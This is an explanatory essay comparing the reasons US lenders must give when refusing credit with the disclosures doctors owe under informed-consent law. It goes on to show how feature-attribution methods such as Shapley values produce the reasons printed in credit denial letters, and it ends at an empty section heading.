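# What credit adverse-action notices and medical consent law teach about mandated AI explanations

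## Why credit law and medical law require explanations

A mandated explanation is a statement of reasons, risks or workings that the law requires a decision-maker, adviser or developer to give. Two long-standing examples in the United States come from lending and medicine. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, a lender that rejects a credit application must give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Before treating a patient, a doctor must describe the proposed treatment, its risks and the alternatives. A patient who then agrees to the treatment has given informed consent.

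Congress created the duty to explain adverse credit decisions in a single statute in 1976. Judges developed the duty to explain medical treatment case by case, and the most influential decisions came between 1957 and 1972. Legislators have since written explanation duties into data protection and artificial intelligence laws. The two older regimes offer decades of experience with what such duties do in practice.

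### The right to reasons for a refusal

Before 1976, American lenders could reject an applicant without giving a reason. In its report on the 1976 bill, included in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), the Senate banking committee found that creditors, with few exceptions, told applicants only that they had been rejected. The committee believed that creditors saw no point in the effort or possible embarrassment of explaining their decisions when no law required it.

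The original Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covered only discrimination by sex or marital status. When Congress considered amending it, Americans owed nearly $200 billion in consumer credit, not counting home mortgages, and the committee thought credit had become "a virtual necessity of life." In March 1976, Congress passed the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, which extended the ban to race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and protected people who had used their rights under consumer credit law. The amendments also gave rejected applicants a right to a statement of reasons, which the committee called a first in federal legislation.

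The committee's main argument for the new right was that it would discourage discrimination, because a creditor who knows he may have to explain a decision is much less likely to base it on improper grounds. The federal Office of Consumer Affairs made the same point in a memo urging President Ford to sign the bill. If the argument is right, the requirement helps even applicants who throw the letter away unread, because it affects how the lender decides. Both bodies were predicting how lenders would respond to the incentive, and neither offered evidence that explaining decisions had ever changed who got credit.

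The committee also hoped that giving reasons would educate applicants. Those who learned that they had been turned down for a recent job change or too much existing debt would know where they stood, and better-informed borrowers would make the market more competitive. Applicants could also correct wrong or incomplete information that a lender had relied on. The committee had some experience to draw on for this last benefit. Lenders that had volunteered their reasons found that applicants often corrected or added to their applications, after which the lender changed its decision and made a profitable loan. National BankAmericard, the card network later renamed Visa, was already recommending that its member banks give reasons.

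The dispute in committee was over cost. Lenders testified that giving written reasons in every case would be expensive, consumer advocates thought the figures were inflated, and some argued that a written reason in every file would make the discrimination ban easier to enforce. The committee settled for reasons on request and made clear that it expected a short checklist to be enough, not a long personal letter. It reprinted sample letters, including one that listed six stock reasons plus "other," but cautioned that they were not necessarily ideal. The committee's bill had asked for a "concise indication" of the applicant's deficiencies. The enacted text is stricter, at least on its face, because a statement suffices only if it contains "the specific reasons" for the action. Lenders, regulators and courts have argued over the meaning of "specific" ever since.

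### Who sends a notice, and when

A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must also give reasons if it takes "adverse action," which the US Congress defined as denying or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, or refusing to lend on substantially the terms or in the amount requested. It doesn't have to give reasons for refusing more credit to a customer who is already in arrears or who tries to spend past an agreed limit. The lender can either send its reasons with its decision or notify the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them, and then answer within 30 days of the request. Lenders that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally.

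The Federal Reserve Board implemented ECOA through Regulation B. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York circulated the *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments* (1976) to its member banks that July. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a guide by a Federal Reserve examiner (Collazo, 2021), covers some of the harder cases. A lender that answers an application with different terms has made a counteroffer. If the applicant does not accept it within 90 days, the lender owes an adverse-action notice, unless it included one with the counteroffer. Whether an inquiry counts as an application depends on how the lender responds, regardless of what the consumer thought the conversation was. Someone who only asks about mortgage terms has not applied. But if the loan officer considers that person's circumstances, decides against lending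 and says so, the inquiry becomes an application and the lender must provide a notice.

A second notice, required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), often accompanies the first. The FCRA governs credit bureaus and the files they keep on people. When a lender refuses credit wholly or partly because of information in such a file, it must say so and name the bureau, so that the person can check the file. As Collazo notes, the FCRA protects only consumers, while ECOA also covers businesses that apply for credit, but the FCRA extends beyond credit to decisions about jobs and insurance. The FCRA notice supplements the ECOA notice, which gives the reasons for the refusal, by identifying where the information came from.

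Both failed in the case of Terry Fischl, a 27-year-old homeowner with two sales jobs who applied for $12,000 toward a BMW in 1980. General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), the carmaker's lending arm, turned him down in a form letter, citing "credit references are insufficient." The credit supervisor's actual concerns were that Fischl's credit history was short and included no sustained monthly payments as large as the car would require. GMAC had also obtained a credit report, which wrongly listed one of his current jobs as a past one, but GMAC marked the letter's section on outside information "disclosure inapplicable."

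In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit overturned a judgment in GMAC's favor. It found that the letter served none of the Senate committee's purposes, because Fischl could not use it to improve his application, correct mistakes in his record or guard against discrimination. The court also held that GMAC should have given Fischl an FCRA notice because his credit report had contributed to the refusal, whether or not anything in it was unfavorable. The trial judge had excused the missing notice on the ground that the report contained nothing unfavorable. GMAC's staff gave Fischl better reasons when he telephoned, but this did not help GMAC's case.

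### How judges built informed consent

Medical disclosure has no comparable founding statute. For a long time, consent law mostly concerned unauthorized touching, which courts treated as battery. Doctors had to disclose the nature of the procedure. Liability for withholding other important facts began with a 1957 California case, according to LSU Law's *Informed Consent*. In Katz and Holder's *Informed Consent*, Jay Katz described the doctrine that followed as judges' "groping efforts" to work out what doctors owe their patients, and the early opinions support his description.

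Martin Salgo, aged 55, had leg cramps and probably a blocked aorta. Doctors at Stanford injected dye into the aorta and took X-rays to find the blockage. He woke the next morning with his legs paralyzed. His doctors admitted that they had not explained the possible dangers. In *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957), the California Court of Appeal declared that a physician who withholds facts necessary for "an intelligent consent" is liable, and that he may not play down known dangers to get a patient to agree. In the same passage, the judges worried that a full list of remote risks could frighten a patient out of worthwhile surgery, and they allowed the doctor "a certain amount of discretion" consistent with the full disclosure that informed consent requires. It is hard to see how a doctor could confidently follow both rules. The judges set aside the Salgo family's $213,355 award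 and ordered a new trial because the jury had received faulty instructions.

Three years later, the Supreme Court of Kansas decided *Natanson v. Kline* (1960). Irma Natanson had suffered severe chest injuries from cobalt radiation, then a new therapy, after a mastectomy. Her radiologist testified that he had known he was taking a "calculated risk," but nothing in the evidence indicated that he had told her. The court started from the principle of "thorough-going self determination", under which a person of sound mind may refuse even life-saving surgery and a doctor may not use deception to get around the refusal. But it limited the duty to what a reasonable medical practitioner would disclose, so patients were entitled to roughly what doctors customarily told them.

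In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit refused to let the medical profession set its own standard for what patients must be told. Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI typist with pain between his shoulder blades. His surgeon, Dr. Spence, recommended a laminectomy, the removal of part of a vertebra, but did not mention the roughly one-in-a-hundred risk of paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied that it was no more serious than any other. A day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. The cause of the paralysis remained in dispute. At trial, Spence argued that withholding the risk was good medical practice because knowing the risk might deter patients from surgery they needed.

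Judge Robinson, who wrote the opinion, thought a doctor had no right to make that choice. Because the patient decides, the patient's need for information determines what the doctor must disclose. (Many other courts kept the professional standard, and courts remain divided between the two.) Robinson also held that the doctor must volunteer the information, because patients may be too confused, intimidated or ashamed to ask, and few would know what to ask without some prior explanation.

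### Before the decision and after it

A lender sends a credit notice to justify a decision it has already made about an applicant. A doctor has a consent conversation before treatment so that the patient can decide whether to go ahead. Nearly all the differences in what the two explanations contain come from who makes the decision and whether it has already been made.

Neither man would have learned what he needed from the other's kind of explanation. Spence could have told Canterbury, truthfully, that he recommended surgery because an X-ray study had shown a defect near the fourth thoracic vertebra. That would have been an excellent reason for the decision, since it was specific and was the factor Spence relied on, but Canterbury still would not have known about the one percent risk of paralysis. Similarly, GMAC could have sent Fischl a careful account of the risks of car loans and the alternatives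 to them, and he still would not have known why it had refused him.

The rule about asking fits the same pattern. Giving reasons only on request is tolerable in credit because a rejected applicant knows there is something to ask about, whereas a patient who has never heard of a risk doesn't know to ask about it. The remedies also differ. A doctor who doesn't disclose a risk owes damages only if the risk comes about and a prudent person, properly informed, would have declined the treatment. A rejected applicant can win punitive damages from a reckless lender without proving any loss.

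Credit explanations can also inform a choice the applicant has yet to make. An applicant refused by one lender may apply to another, and the Senate committee plainly wanted applicants to use the reasons they got. An applicant who receives a counteroffer still has to decide whether to accept it. But even in these cases the reasons describe what the lender did, so their truth depends on how the lender actually decided, while the truth of a consent disclosure depends on what the treatment does to people.

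### What there is to explain

The word "explanation" is used for three different things. An explanation of one decision gives a person the reasons for the outcome of a particular case. An explanation of a system describes how a process works across many cases, including its inputs, its usual outputs and how often it goes wrong. A report on a developer's conduct describes what an organization did in building, testing and running a system, including where it failed and whether it followed its own rules.

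ECOA entitles the applicant to an explanation of one decision only. Explanations of lending systems did exist in 1976. The Senate committee printed one for legislators, a table from a large retailer that scored its credit customers. In the table, the share of money owed that was two to eight months overdue fell from 10.23 percent in the lowest score band to 2.02 percent in the highest. Congress also preserved litigants' power to obtain a lender's standards in court and asked regulators for yearly compliance reports, but the lender did not have to include any of this information in its letter to the applicant.

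Informed consent is closer to explaining a system, although its purpose is to help one person choose. The one percent figure in *Canterbury* is a fact about laminectomies in general, which the doctor must select and present because it matters to this patient. Judge Robinson's main topics for disclosure were the hazards of the treatment, the alternatives and the likely result of doing nothing, and did not include the surgeon's own past results. Neither the credit duty nor the medical one gives the individual a report on conduct, so neither is a direct precedent for requiring such a report from an AI developer.

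### Four tests

Whatever its object, an explanation can fail in four separate ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

- Is it specific? The words should belong to the case in hand. A GMAC employee conceded at trial that "many things" could come under the phrase in Fischl's letter.
- Is it accurate? A reason for a refusal must name a factor that the decision really turned on, a property that researchers call faithfulness. A stated risk must match what doctors know about the treatment.
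- Is it understood? The law asks less here than one might expect. Under *Canterbury* a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to inform has done his duty, even if the patient does not fully grasp what he said. Judge Robinson was confident that only an exceptional patient would fail to follow a plain account, which is a claim about people that somebody can check.
- Is it usable? A patient should be able to choose with it. An applicant should be able to correct an error, contest the refusal or change something that would alter the outcome; a reason that allows the last of these is an actionable one.

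A reason can pass three of the tests and still fail the fourth. The Senate committee gave short residence in the area as one example of a helpful reason. That reason is specific, may well be accurate and is easy to understand, but the applicant can do nothing about it except wait.

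## What counts as a specific reason for refusing credit

Congress required lenders to give "the specific reasons" for a refusal but did not define "specific." The Federal Reserve Board defined the term in Regulation B, which the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the lender's statement to be specific and to indicate the principal reason or reasons for the adverse action. A lender does not meet this requirement by saying that the refusal followed from its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score.

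Both of those answers can be true, but they apply to nearly everyone the lender turns down. A lender that requires 150 points could give the same reason, a failing score, to an applicant with a bankruptcy and to one who had just changed jobs.

### Naming the factor

Most of the detail is in the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. Some of its examples date back at least to a Federal Reserve interpretation that took effect in April 1983, which the Fifth Circuit quoted in Terry Fischl's case.

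Under the commentary, a lender must name and accurately describe the factors that mattered most in its decision. Factors are the items of information that the lender considers or scores, such as income or time at an address. The lender doesn't have to give a set number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that uses a scoring system must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if there are more than four.

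The lender may, however, leave out how or why the factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." Applicants lose little by this, since few will think they have lived somewhere too long. The omission matters more in another of the CFPB's examples. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must write "age of automobile," even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. The applicant then knows that the car's age mattered, but not whether the car was too old or too new.

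The reasons a lender can give depend on how it made the decision. A lender might score every application and then have a loan officer review those that pass. An applicant who fails the scoring must get reasons from the scorecard. If she passes and the officer turns her down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the scorecard covered the same items. Some lenders also have a gray band of scores that neither pass nor fail, where the officer decides, and a refusal in that band requires reasons from both stages. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy or the applicant being a minor, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

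The CFPB limits when a lender can cite an incomplete application as the reason for refusing credit, because it would otherwise be a convenient excuse. The lender must have lacked enough data to decide, and the applicant must have been able to supply what was missing. A lender that had enough data and used it to refuse must explain the refusal.

A lender also cannot simply pass on the reasons that accompany a credit score. When a lender uses a credit bureau's score in a refusal, the FCRA requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. Those factors explain the score, but the lender may have refused the loan for another reason, such as the value of the collateral, so the CFPB does not accept them as a substitute for the reasons ECOA requires. Disclosing that a credit report played a part is not enough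 either. If the lender refused the application because of late payments in the report, it must give the late payments as the reason.

### The checklist

Lenders may write their own letters, but many of them have no need to. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample forms, and a lender that uses them properly has complied with the rule. Form C-1, the general notice of refusal, has 23 reasons with a space to mark each one, followed by a blank for any other. Here they are by subject, in slightly shortened wording:

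| Subject | Reasons on Form C-1 |
|---|---|
| Application | Incomplete |
| Credit references | Too few; unacceptable type; could not verify |
| Employment | Temporary or irregular; length; could not verify |
| Income and debts | Income too low for the amount; obligations excessive for the income; could not verify income |
| Residence | Length; temporary; could not verify |
| Credit record | No file; limited experience; poor performance with this lender; delinquent obligations with others; number of recent inquiries |
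| Legal and collection history | Collection action or judgment; garnishment or attachment; foreclosure or repossession; bankruptcy |
| Collateral | Value or type not sufficient |
| Other | Lender to specify |

Most of these tell the applicant the direction of the problem ("insufficient," "excessive," "poor"), which the commentary does not require. None has room for a figure, so an applicant whose income was too low for the loan learns that it was too low but not what income would have been enough.

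Form C-3 is a letter for lenders that use credit scoring. It briefly explains how scoring systems assign points that reflect the repayment histories of large numbers of customers. It then lists bank references, type of occupation, credit experience and recent inquiries as sample reasons why the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants."

The forms protect a lender only if it marks the reason it used. Marking the closest available reason is not compliance. In the CFPB's example, a lender considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies. It must write "insufficient bank references," because an applicant who read "insufficient credit references" might borrow from another finance company, which would not help. If no printed reason fits, the lender has to add one or fill in the blank, which takes more effort than marking a box and means it can't rely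 on official wording.

### Choosing reasons from a points score

A lender using a scorecard can list the factors easily but will struggle to say which were the principal ones, because the applicant fails on the total score and every factor contributes to it. To rank the factors, the lender has to compare the applicant's points on each one with someone else's.

The CFPB describes two ways for a lender to choose which factors to report as reasons for refusing credit. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average for that factor, then reports the factors where the applicant falls furthest below it. One method uses the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The other uses the average among all applicants.

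For example, a lender might use a scorecard with five factors and a pass mark of 150, and refuse an applicant who scores 130. Card utilization is the share of her credit card limits that she has borrowed. A negative gap means she did better than the average.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Gap | Average, all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 55 | 5 | 70 | 20 |
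| Card utilization | 20 | 35 | 15 | 38 | 18 |
| Length of history | 15 | 22 | 7 | 40 | 25 |
| Inquiries | 25 | 22 | −3 | 24 | −1 |
| Job tenure | 20 | 18 | −2 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 130 | 152 | 22 | 192 | 62 |

A lender that compares the applicant with people who just passed would list card utilization as her main problem, followed by length of history and payment history. A lender that compares her with all applicants would list length of history first, then payment history and utilization. Both letters would be lawful, and neither lender would have made a mistake or hidden anything.

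How much this matters depends on how many reasons the lender gives. If it gives three, the two letters name the same factors in a different order. If it gives only one, the first letter might lead her to pay down her cards, while the second would suggest that she can only wait for her credit history to lengthen. If it gave four, it would have to include a factor on which she had matched or beaten the average, which is not a reason to refuse credit.

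The disagreement comes from the two averages, not from her own file. If her points on a factor are *s*, the average among those who just passed is *p*, and the average among all applicants is *a*, then the two gaps are *p* − *s* and *a* − *s*. Switching from the first method to the second therefore changes the gap by *a* − *p*, whatever her score. On this scorecard the change is 18 points for length of history, 15 for payment history, 3 for utilization and 2 for each of the others. A lender that adopts the second method shifts its stated reasons toward length of history and away from utilization for every applicant it refuses.

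The comparison with those who just passed seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "principal reason." An applicant who asks why she was turned down probably wants to know what separated her from someone who got the loan. Her gaps in that comparison add up to 22 points, close to the 20 she was short, while her gaps in the wider comparison add up to 62. The wider comparison draws on more people, so its averages should be steadier, and it shows where she is weak relative to the lender's whole pool of applicants. But even the comparison with those who just passed doesn't tell her how to guarantee approval. If she raised her utilization score to their average, she would have 145 points, and the lender would refuse her again.

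Lenders may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to either of these two. Since the two can rank the same factors in opposite orders, lenders have a good deal of freedom. This weakens the rule against leaving out a principal reason, because the lender's choice of comparison determines which reasons are principal. Applicants can't check which method was used, since the words "compared with other applicants" in Form C-3 fit both and the lender need not disclose its choice. Feature attribution in machine-learning models involves a similar choice of baseline, usually with many more factors.

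### When an approved phrase is too vague

A lender can closely follow the Federal Reserve Board's model list of reasons and still lose in court. In Fischl's case, the trial judge had ruled for GMAC partly because its stated reason, "credit references are insufficient," resembled an entry on that list. ECOA protects lenders that follow the Board's rules, and the judge thought that protection applied.

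The Fifth Circuit rejected this on two grounds. It read the Board's entry, "insufficient credit references," to mean too few references, and GMAC's version to imply that something was wrong with the ones Fischl had. That distinction is thin, but the court also held that the letter failed even if the two phrases meant the same thing, because a combination of factors had led to the refusal and Fischl could not turn GMAC's phrase into any concrete standard.

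Fischl could hardly have guessed GMAC's standard. GMAC wanted a record of large monthly payments. Fischl was paying $564.80 a month on his mortgage, but GMAC's system did not count mortgage payments. A local bank soon lent him the same amount, $12,000, at a lower rate.

The court described his position by quoting Winnie Taylor's 1980 law review article, *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement*, which covers how the rule applied to lenders' personal judgments and to statistical scoring. Taylor wrote that rejected applicants had severely criticized the reason "insufficient credit references" because it did not tell them how to meet the lender's requirements and only raised the question of what "sufficient" meant.

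To answer her objection, a lender would have to disclose a threshold, such as the number of years of credit history it wants, not just improve its wording. Regulation B requires lenders only to name the factor. The Fifth Circuit's position seems inconsistent. It criticized GMAC for leaving Fischl unaware of its minimum standards, but it also called the Board's interpretation rational, including the part that excuses lenders from explaining how or why a factor counted. A letter that cited "length of credit history" and "size of past monthly payments" would probably have satisfied the Board, but Fischl still would not have known how long a history GMAC wanted, or that his mortgage did not count.

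Other federal agencies had already been stricter than the Board's checklist. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department did not accept "insufficient credit references" unless the lender explained how the references were insufficient. In 1979 the Justice Department obtained a consent judgment that barred the retailer Montgomery Ward from using the phrase without such an explanation. The current Form C-1 has separate entries for the number and type of references, which at least removes the ambiguity that the Fifth Circuit noticed.

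In *Higgins v. JC Penney, Inc.* (1986), the department store chain had turned down a credit applicant, citing "type of credit references" among other reasons. She argued that this did not tell her what had lowered her score, which was that she had no major bank card or gasoline card. The federal court for the Eastern District of Missouri acknowledged that *Fischl* supported her and called the question close, but it ruled for Penney out of deference to the Federal Reserve's regulations. It added that without them it would probably have found a violation. A federal court in Georgia had earlier held that "type of bank references" was too vague, in a suit against the oil company Amoco, but the Missouri court found that decision unhelpful because it contained no analysis.

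So one court could reject the same sort of phrase that another accepted, depending on whether the judges measured it against the purposes of the statute or against the regulator's list. *Fischl* carries more weight because an appeals court decided it, and its argument about usefulness is stronger. Penney could have told Higgins what she needed to know in four words, "no major bank card." But the *Higgins* court also had a point, because a lender that uses wording its regulator has approved can reasonably expect not to be sued for it.

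### Reasons from complex models

In May 2022, the CFPB affirmed in Circular 2022-03 that lenders using complex algorithms owe applicants the same specific reasons as other lenders do. CU Times reported in *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022) that a lender could not use the complexity, opacity or newness of its technology as an excuse. Elizabeth Sullivan of CUNA, a trade association for credit unions, responded that the circular contained no new interpretation of Regulation B and would have little effect on CUNA's members, few of whom relied exclusively on such algorithms.

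She was right about the law. In 1983, the Federal Reserve had applied the duty to give specific reasons equally to scoring systems and human judgment, whether or not the lender understood its own methods. A lender that cannot work out why its model refuses people therefore cannot comply with ECOA while using that model to refuse them.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed the checklist and gave more demanding examples. In one, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, and the lender marks "income insufficient for amount of credit requested." The CFPB thought this would likely break the rule, even if the lender sincerely believed that people in her profession have poor earning prospects, because the lender must disclose that the algorithm used her profession.

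In the circular's other main example, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops or what she buys, and gives "purchasing history" as the reason. The CFPB considered that likely insufficient too, and expected the lender to add details such as the type of establishment, its location or the type of goods. In a 2008 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

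The commentary accepts "length of residence" as specific enough, and Form C-3 lists "type of occupation" as a sample reason, so it is hard at first to see why "purchasing history" is not specific enough. The best answer may be that an applicant has one length of residence and usually one occupation, so she can identify the fact that counted from the name of the factor. She has hundreds of purchases, and cannot tell from "purchasing history" which of them counted against her. The same test explains the preference for "bank references" over "credit references" and the result in *Fischl*. It counts against the result in *Higgins*, since an applicant may have several types of reference and lack several others. Neither the CFPB nor the courts have stated the rule in quite this way, but it fits most of their examples.

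### The withdrawal of the circulars

Neither circular was binding on lenders. The CFPB described them as general statements of policy, which told other enforcement agencies how it read the law. It could withdraw them without the public consultation required to change Regulation B, and did so on May 12, 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) that covered 67 guidance documents.

The agency, by then under new leadership, gave three reasons for the withdrawal. It would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. It was cutting back its own enforcement and so had less need for guidance. And it saw no strong reason to protect anyone who had relied on the documents, since guidance is generally not binding. None of these was a criticism of what either circular said about specific reasons. The agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final,"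 but said that during its review it would not prioritize enforcement against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* page, which the law firm last updated in April 2026, still listed both circulars as withdrawn.

The statute, the regulation and the official commentary all stayed in force, as the National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), told lawyers who represent consumers. It added that those lawyers could still use the circulars' reasoning in court. The NCLC is an interested party, but its advice is sound for most of what the circulars contained. The rule against marking the closest reason on the form comes from Appendix C, so the lender that rejects an applicant for her profession and blames her income faces the same legal risk as before. The shopping example is easier to challenge. A lender could now argue that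 "purchasing history" names the factor and that the commentary requires nothing more, and an applicant would have to answer with *Fischl* and the example about bank references.

The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. The three changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, do not alter the rules on specific reasons, but one affects what an applicant can do with a reason once she has it. It removes the "effects test," under which a lending policy could be unlawful because it fell more heavily on a protected group, whatever the lender intended. An applicant who learns that her occupation or the age of her car counted against her, and who suspects that the factor mostly screens out people of her race or sex, can no longer rely on that test under Regulation B. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity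 Act Protections in Regulation B* criticizes the amendment as dismantling fair-lending enforcement. The Senate committee had wanted specific reasons chiefly as an aid to the ban on discrimination, which covers less under the amended regulation.

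## Whether the stated reason is the real one

A lender can give a specific reason that is false, such as citing an applicant's income when it rejected her because of her profession. The official commentary on Regulation B forbids this, requiring that the stated reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored."

The words "actually considered" make accuracy depend on how the lender evaluated this application. An applicant's income may be so low that any lender would have refused her, but if this lender never looked at it, income is not an accurate reason.

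Computer scientists have a similar notion, which they call faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called an explanation faithful if it reflects how a model really reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be one without the other, and the applicant can judge only whether it is plausible. "Income insufficient" would seem reasonable even if it were not the real reason, while "age of automobile" looks like a mistake but may be true.

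The law requires lenders to give the reasons for their decisions, and a model may be only part of a decision. If a loan officer turns down someone the model would have approved, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model gives the wrong reason.

### From a model's output to a letter

With a points scorecard, the lender can read each factor's contribution off a table, but many machine-learning models have no such table. A common type adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, so the effect of card utilization on one applicant's score can depend on her income, payment history and everything else in the file. The model estimates each applicant's probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone above a cutoff.

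The lender fills in the letter by running a second procedure on the finished model. It chooses a baseline, such as the average approved applicant, and uses a feature attribution method to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's among the inputs. Then it groups the inputs that share a printed reason, ranks the groups and prints the reasons for the top few.

How a lender groups inputs can change which reason comes first in the letter, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Suppose that high utilization this month lowers an applicant's score by 15 points, high average utilization over the past six months lowers it by another 15, and a recent default lowers it by 20. The default comes first if the lender ranks each input separately, but utilization comes first, with 30 points, if the lender combines the two utilization inputs.

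Two attribution methods dominate the research. *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on an older idea from game theory.

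### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed how a team should divide its joint earnings. Each member's share is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time. When the method is applied to a credit model, the members are the applicant's factors and the earnings are the model's output.

Let *N* be the set of all *n* factors, and let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest are at the baseline. The Shapley value of factor *i* is

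φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of factors in it. The second bracket is what factor *i* adds to the factors already present. The first is the share of all orderings in which exactly those factors come before it.

The values always add up to the full difference between the applicant and the baseline, so no part of the refusal goes unexplained. Two factors that play the same role get the same value, and a factor that never changes the output gets zero. These properties are useful in a legal notice. But calculating the values from every subset of factors takes a lot of computation, since 30 factors have over a billion subsets. Software therefore samples the subsets or, for tree models, uses the structure of the trees to get an exact answer quickly.

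### Two sufficient causes

Suppose a model refuses anyone whose card utilization is above 80 percent or who has a recent default. If an applicant has both, which was the reason for the refusal?

One natural test of whether a factor mattered is to change it, leave the rest alone and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has a default on her record and high credit utilization. If her utilization falls to 30 percent, she is still refused because of the default. If the default is removed, she is still refused because of her utilization. The test therefore counts neither factor as a reason for the refusal, even though either one was enough to cause it.

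Shapley values avoid that result by averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors can be added. Here a refusal counts as 1, an approval counts as 0, and the baseline is an applicant with neither problem. If utilization is added first, it turns an approval into a refusal and adds 1. If it is added second, the applicant has already been refused because of the default, so it adds 0. Utilization therefore gets one half, and the default gets one half by the same reasoning.

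The first answer plainly conflicts with the law. The commentary requires a lender to name any fact that triggers an automatic refusal, and this applicant has two. American courts faced the same problem in old cases where two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Some held the person who caused one fire liable even though the house would have burned anyway. By the same logic, the lender should list both utilization and the default.

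But the order in which the lender checks the file could change this. Suppose its system checks for defaults first and stops as soon as it finds one. Then the lender never considered her utilization, and a letter citing it would be inaccurate, even though the next check would have denied her for it. Whether a factor was "actually considered" depends on the system's steps as well as its outputs, and the Shapley calculation can't detect those steps because it uses only the model's output for each combination of facts.

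Another problem appears when we compare this rule with a more lenient one that refuses only applicants with both high utilization and a recent default.

| | Either fact is enough | Both facts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome with high utilization only | Refused | Approved |
| Outcome with a recent default only | Refused | Approved |
| Outcome with both | Refused | Refused |
| Score of each fact by removal | 0 | 1 |
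| Shapley value of each fact | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two rules produce identical Shapley values and identical letters. But an applicant must fix both problems under the first rule, and only the easier one under the second. Both letters satisfy the accuracy requirement because each names two factors that the lender considered and that led to the refusal. Neither letter explains how the factors combined, and Regulation B does not require the lender to disclose this.

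Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and colleagues (2024) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For reasonably flexible models, a large family of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond if a factor changed. A lender shouldn't use the attributions for such predictions, which they were not built to make, though the theorem does not make the attributions themselves false.

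### When a factor is "absent"

The formula needs the model's output when some factors are missing, but a credit model usually requires a value in every field. The software can fill the gaps in two main ways.

Suppose a model refuses applicants only if their utilization is above 80 percent, which is true of a fifth of all applicants. The file also records the number of cards near their limit, which the model doesn't use but which tracks utilization perfectly. The first way fills the gaps with values drawn from the general pool of applicants, whatever the values of the known factors. For a refused applicant, utilization then gets the whole 0.8 difference between certain refusal and the 20 percent average, and the number of cards gets zero.

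The second way fills the gaps with values from people who resemble the applicant on the factors already known. The number of cards is then enough to predict the refusal, so the method assigns 0.4 to each of the two factors. A lender using this method could tell an applicant that she was refused because of a factor the model never used.

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) discussed this choice in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, with credit risk as one of their examples. They concluded that the first method suits someone who wants to know what a model does, while the second suits a scientist who wants to learn about the world from the data. The legal wording for adverse-action notices seems to require lenders to use the first method or something close to it, because a factor the model didn't use was not "actually considered or scored."

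But this method mixes one person's facts with another's, so it runs the model on applicants who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The training data includes nobody like that, so the model's output for such a person may mean very little.

Marques-Silva and colleagues built small models in which a factor irrelevant to the decision received a larger SHAP score than one that mattered, even when the software calculated every score exactly. A lender can therefore run the standard software correctly and still rank an irrelevant factor above a real one, though these small models don't establish how often this happens with real credit models. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) redefines the scores around sets of facts that are sufficient for the decision, which removes the known examples of this fault and adds little computing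 time. The new definition would not distinguish between the two rules in the table, because the two facts play equal parts in each rule.

### Tests on credit models

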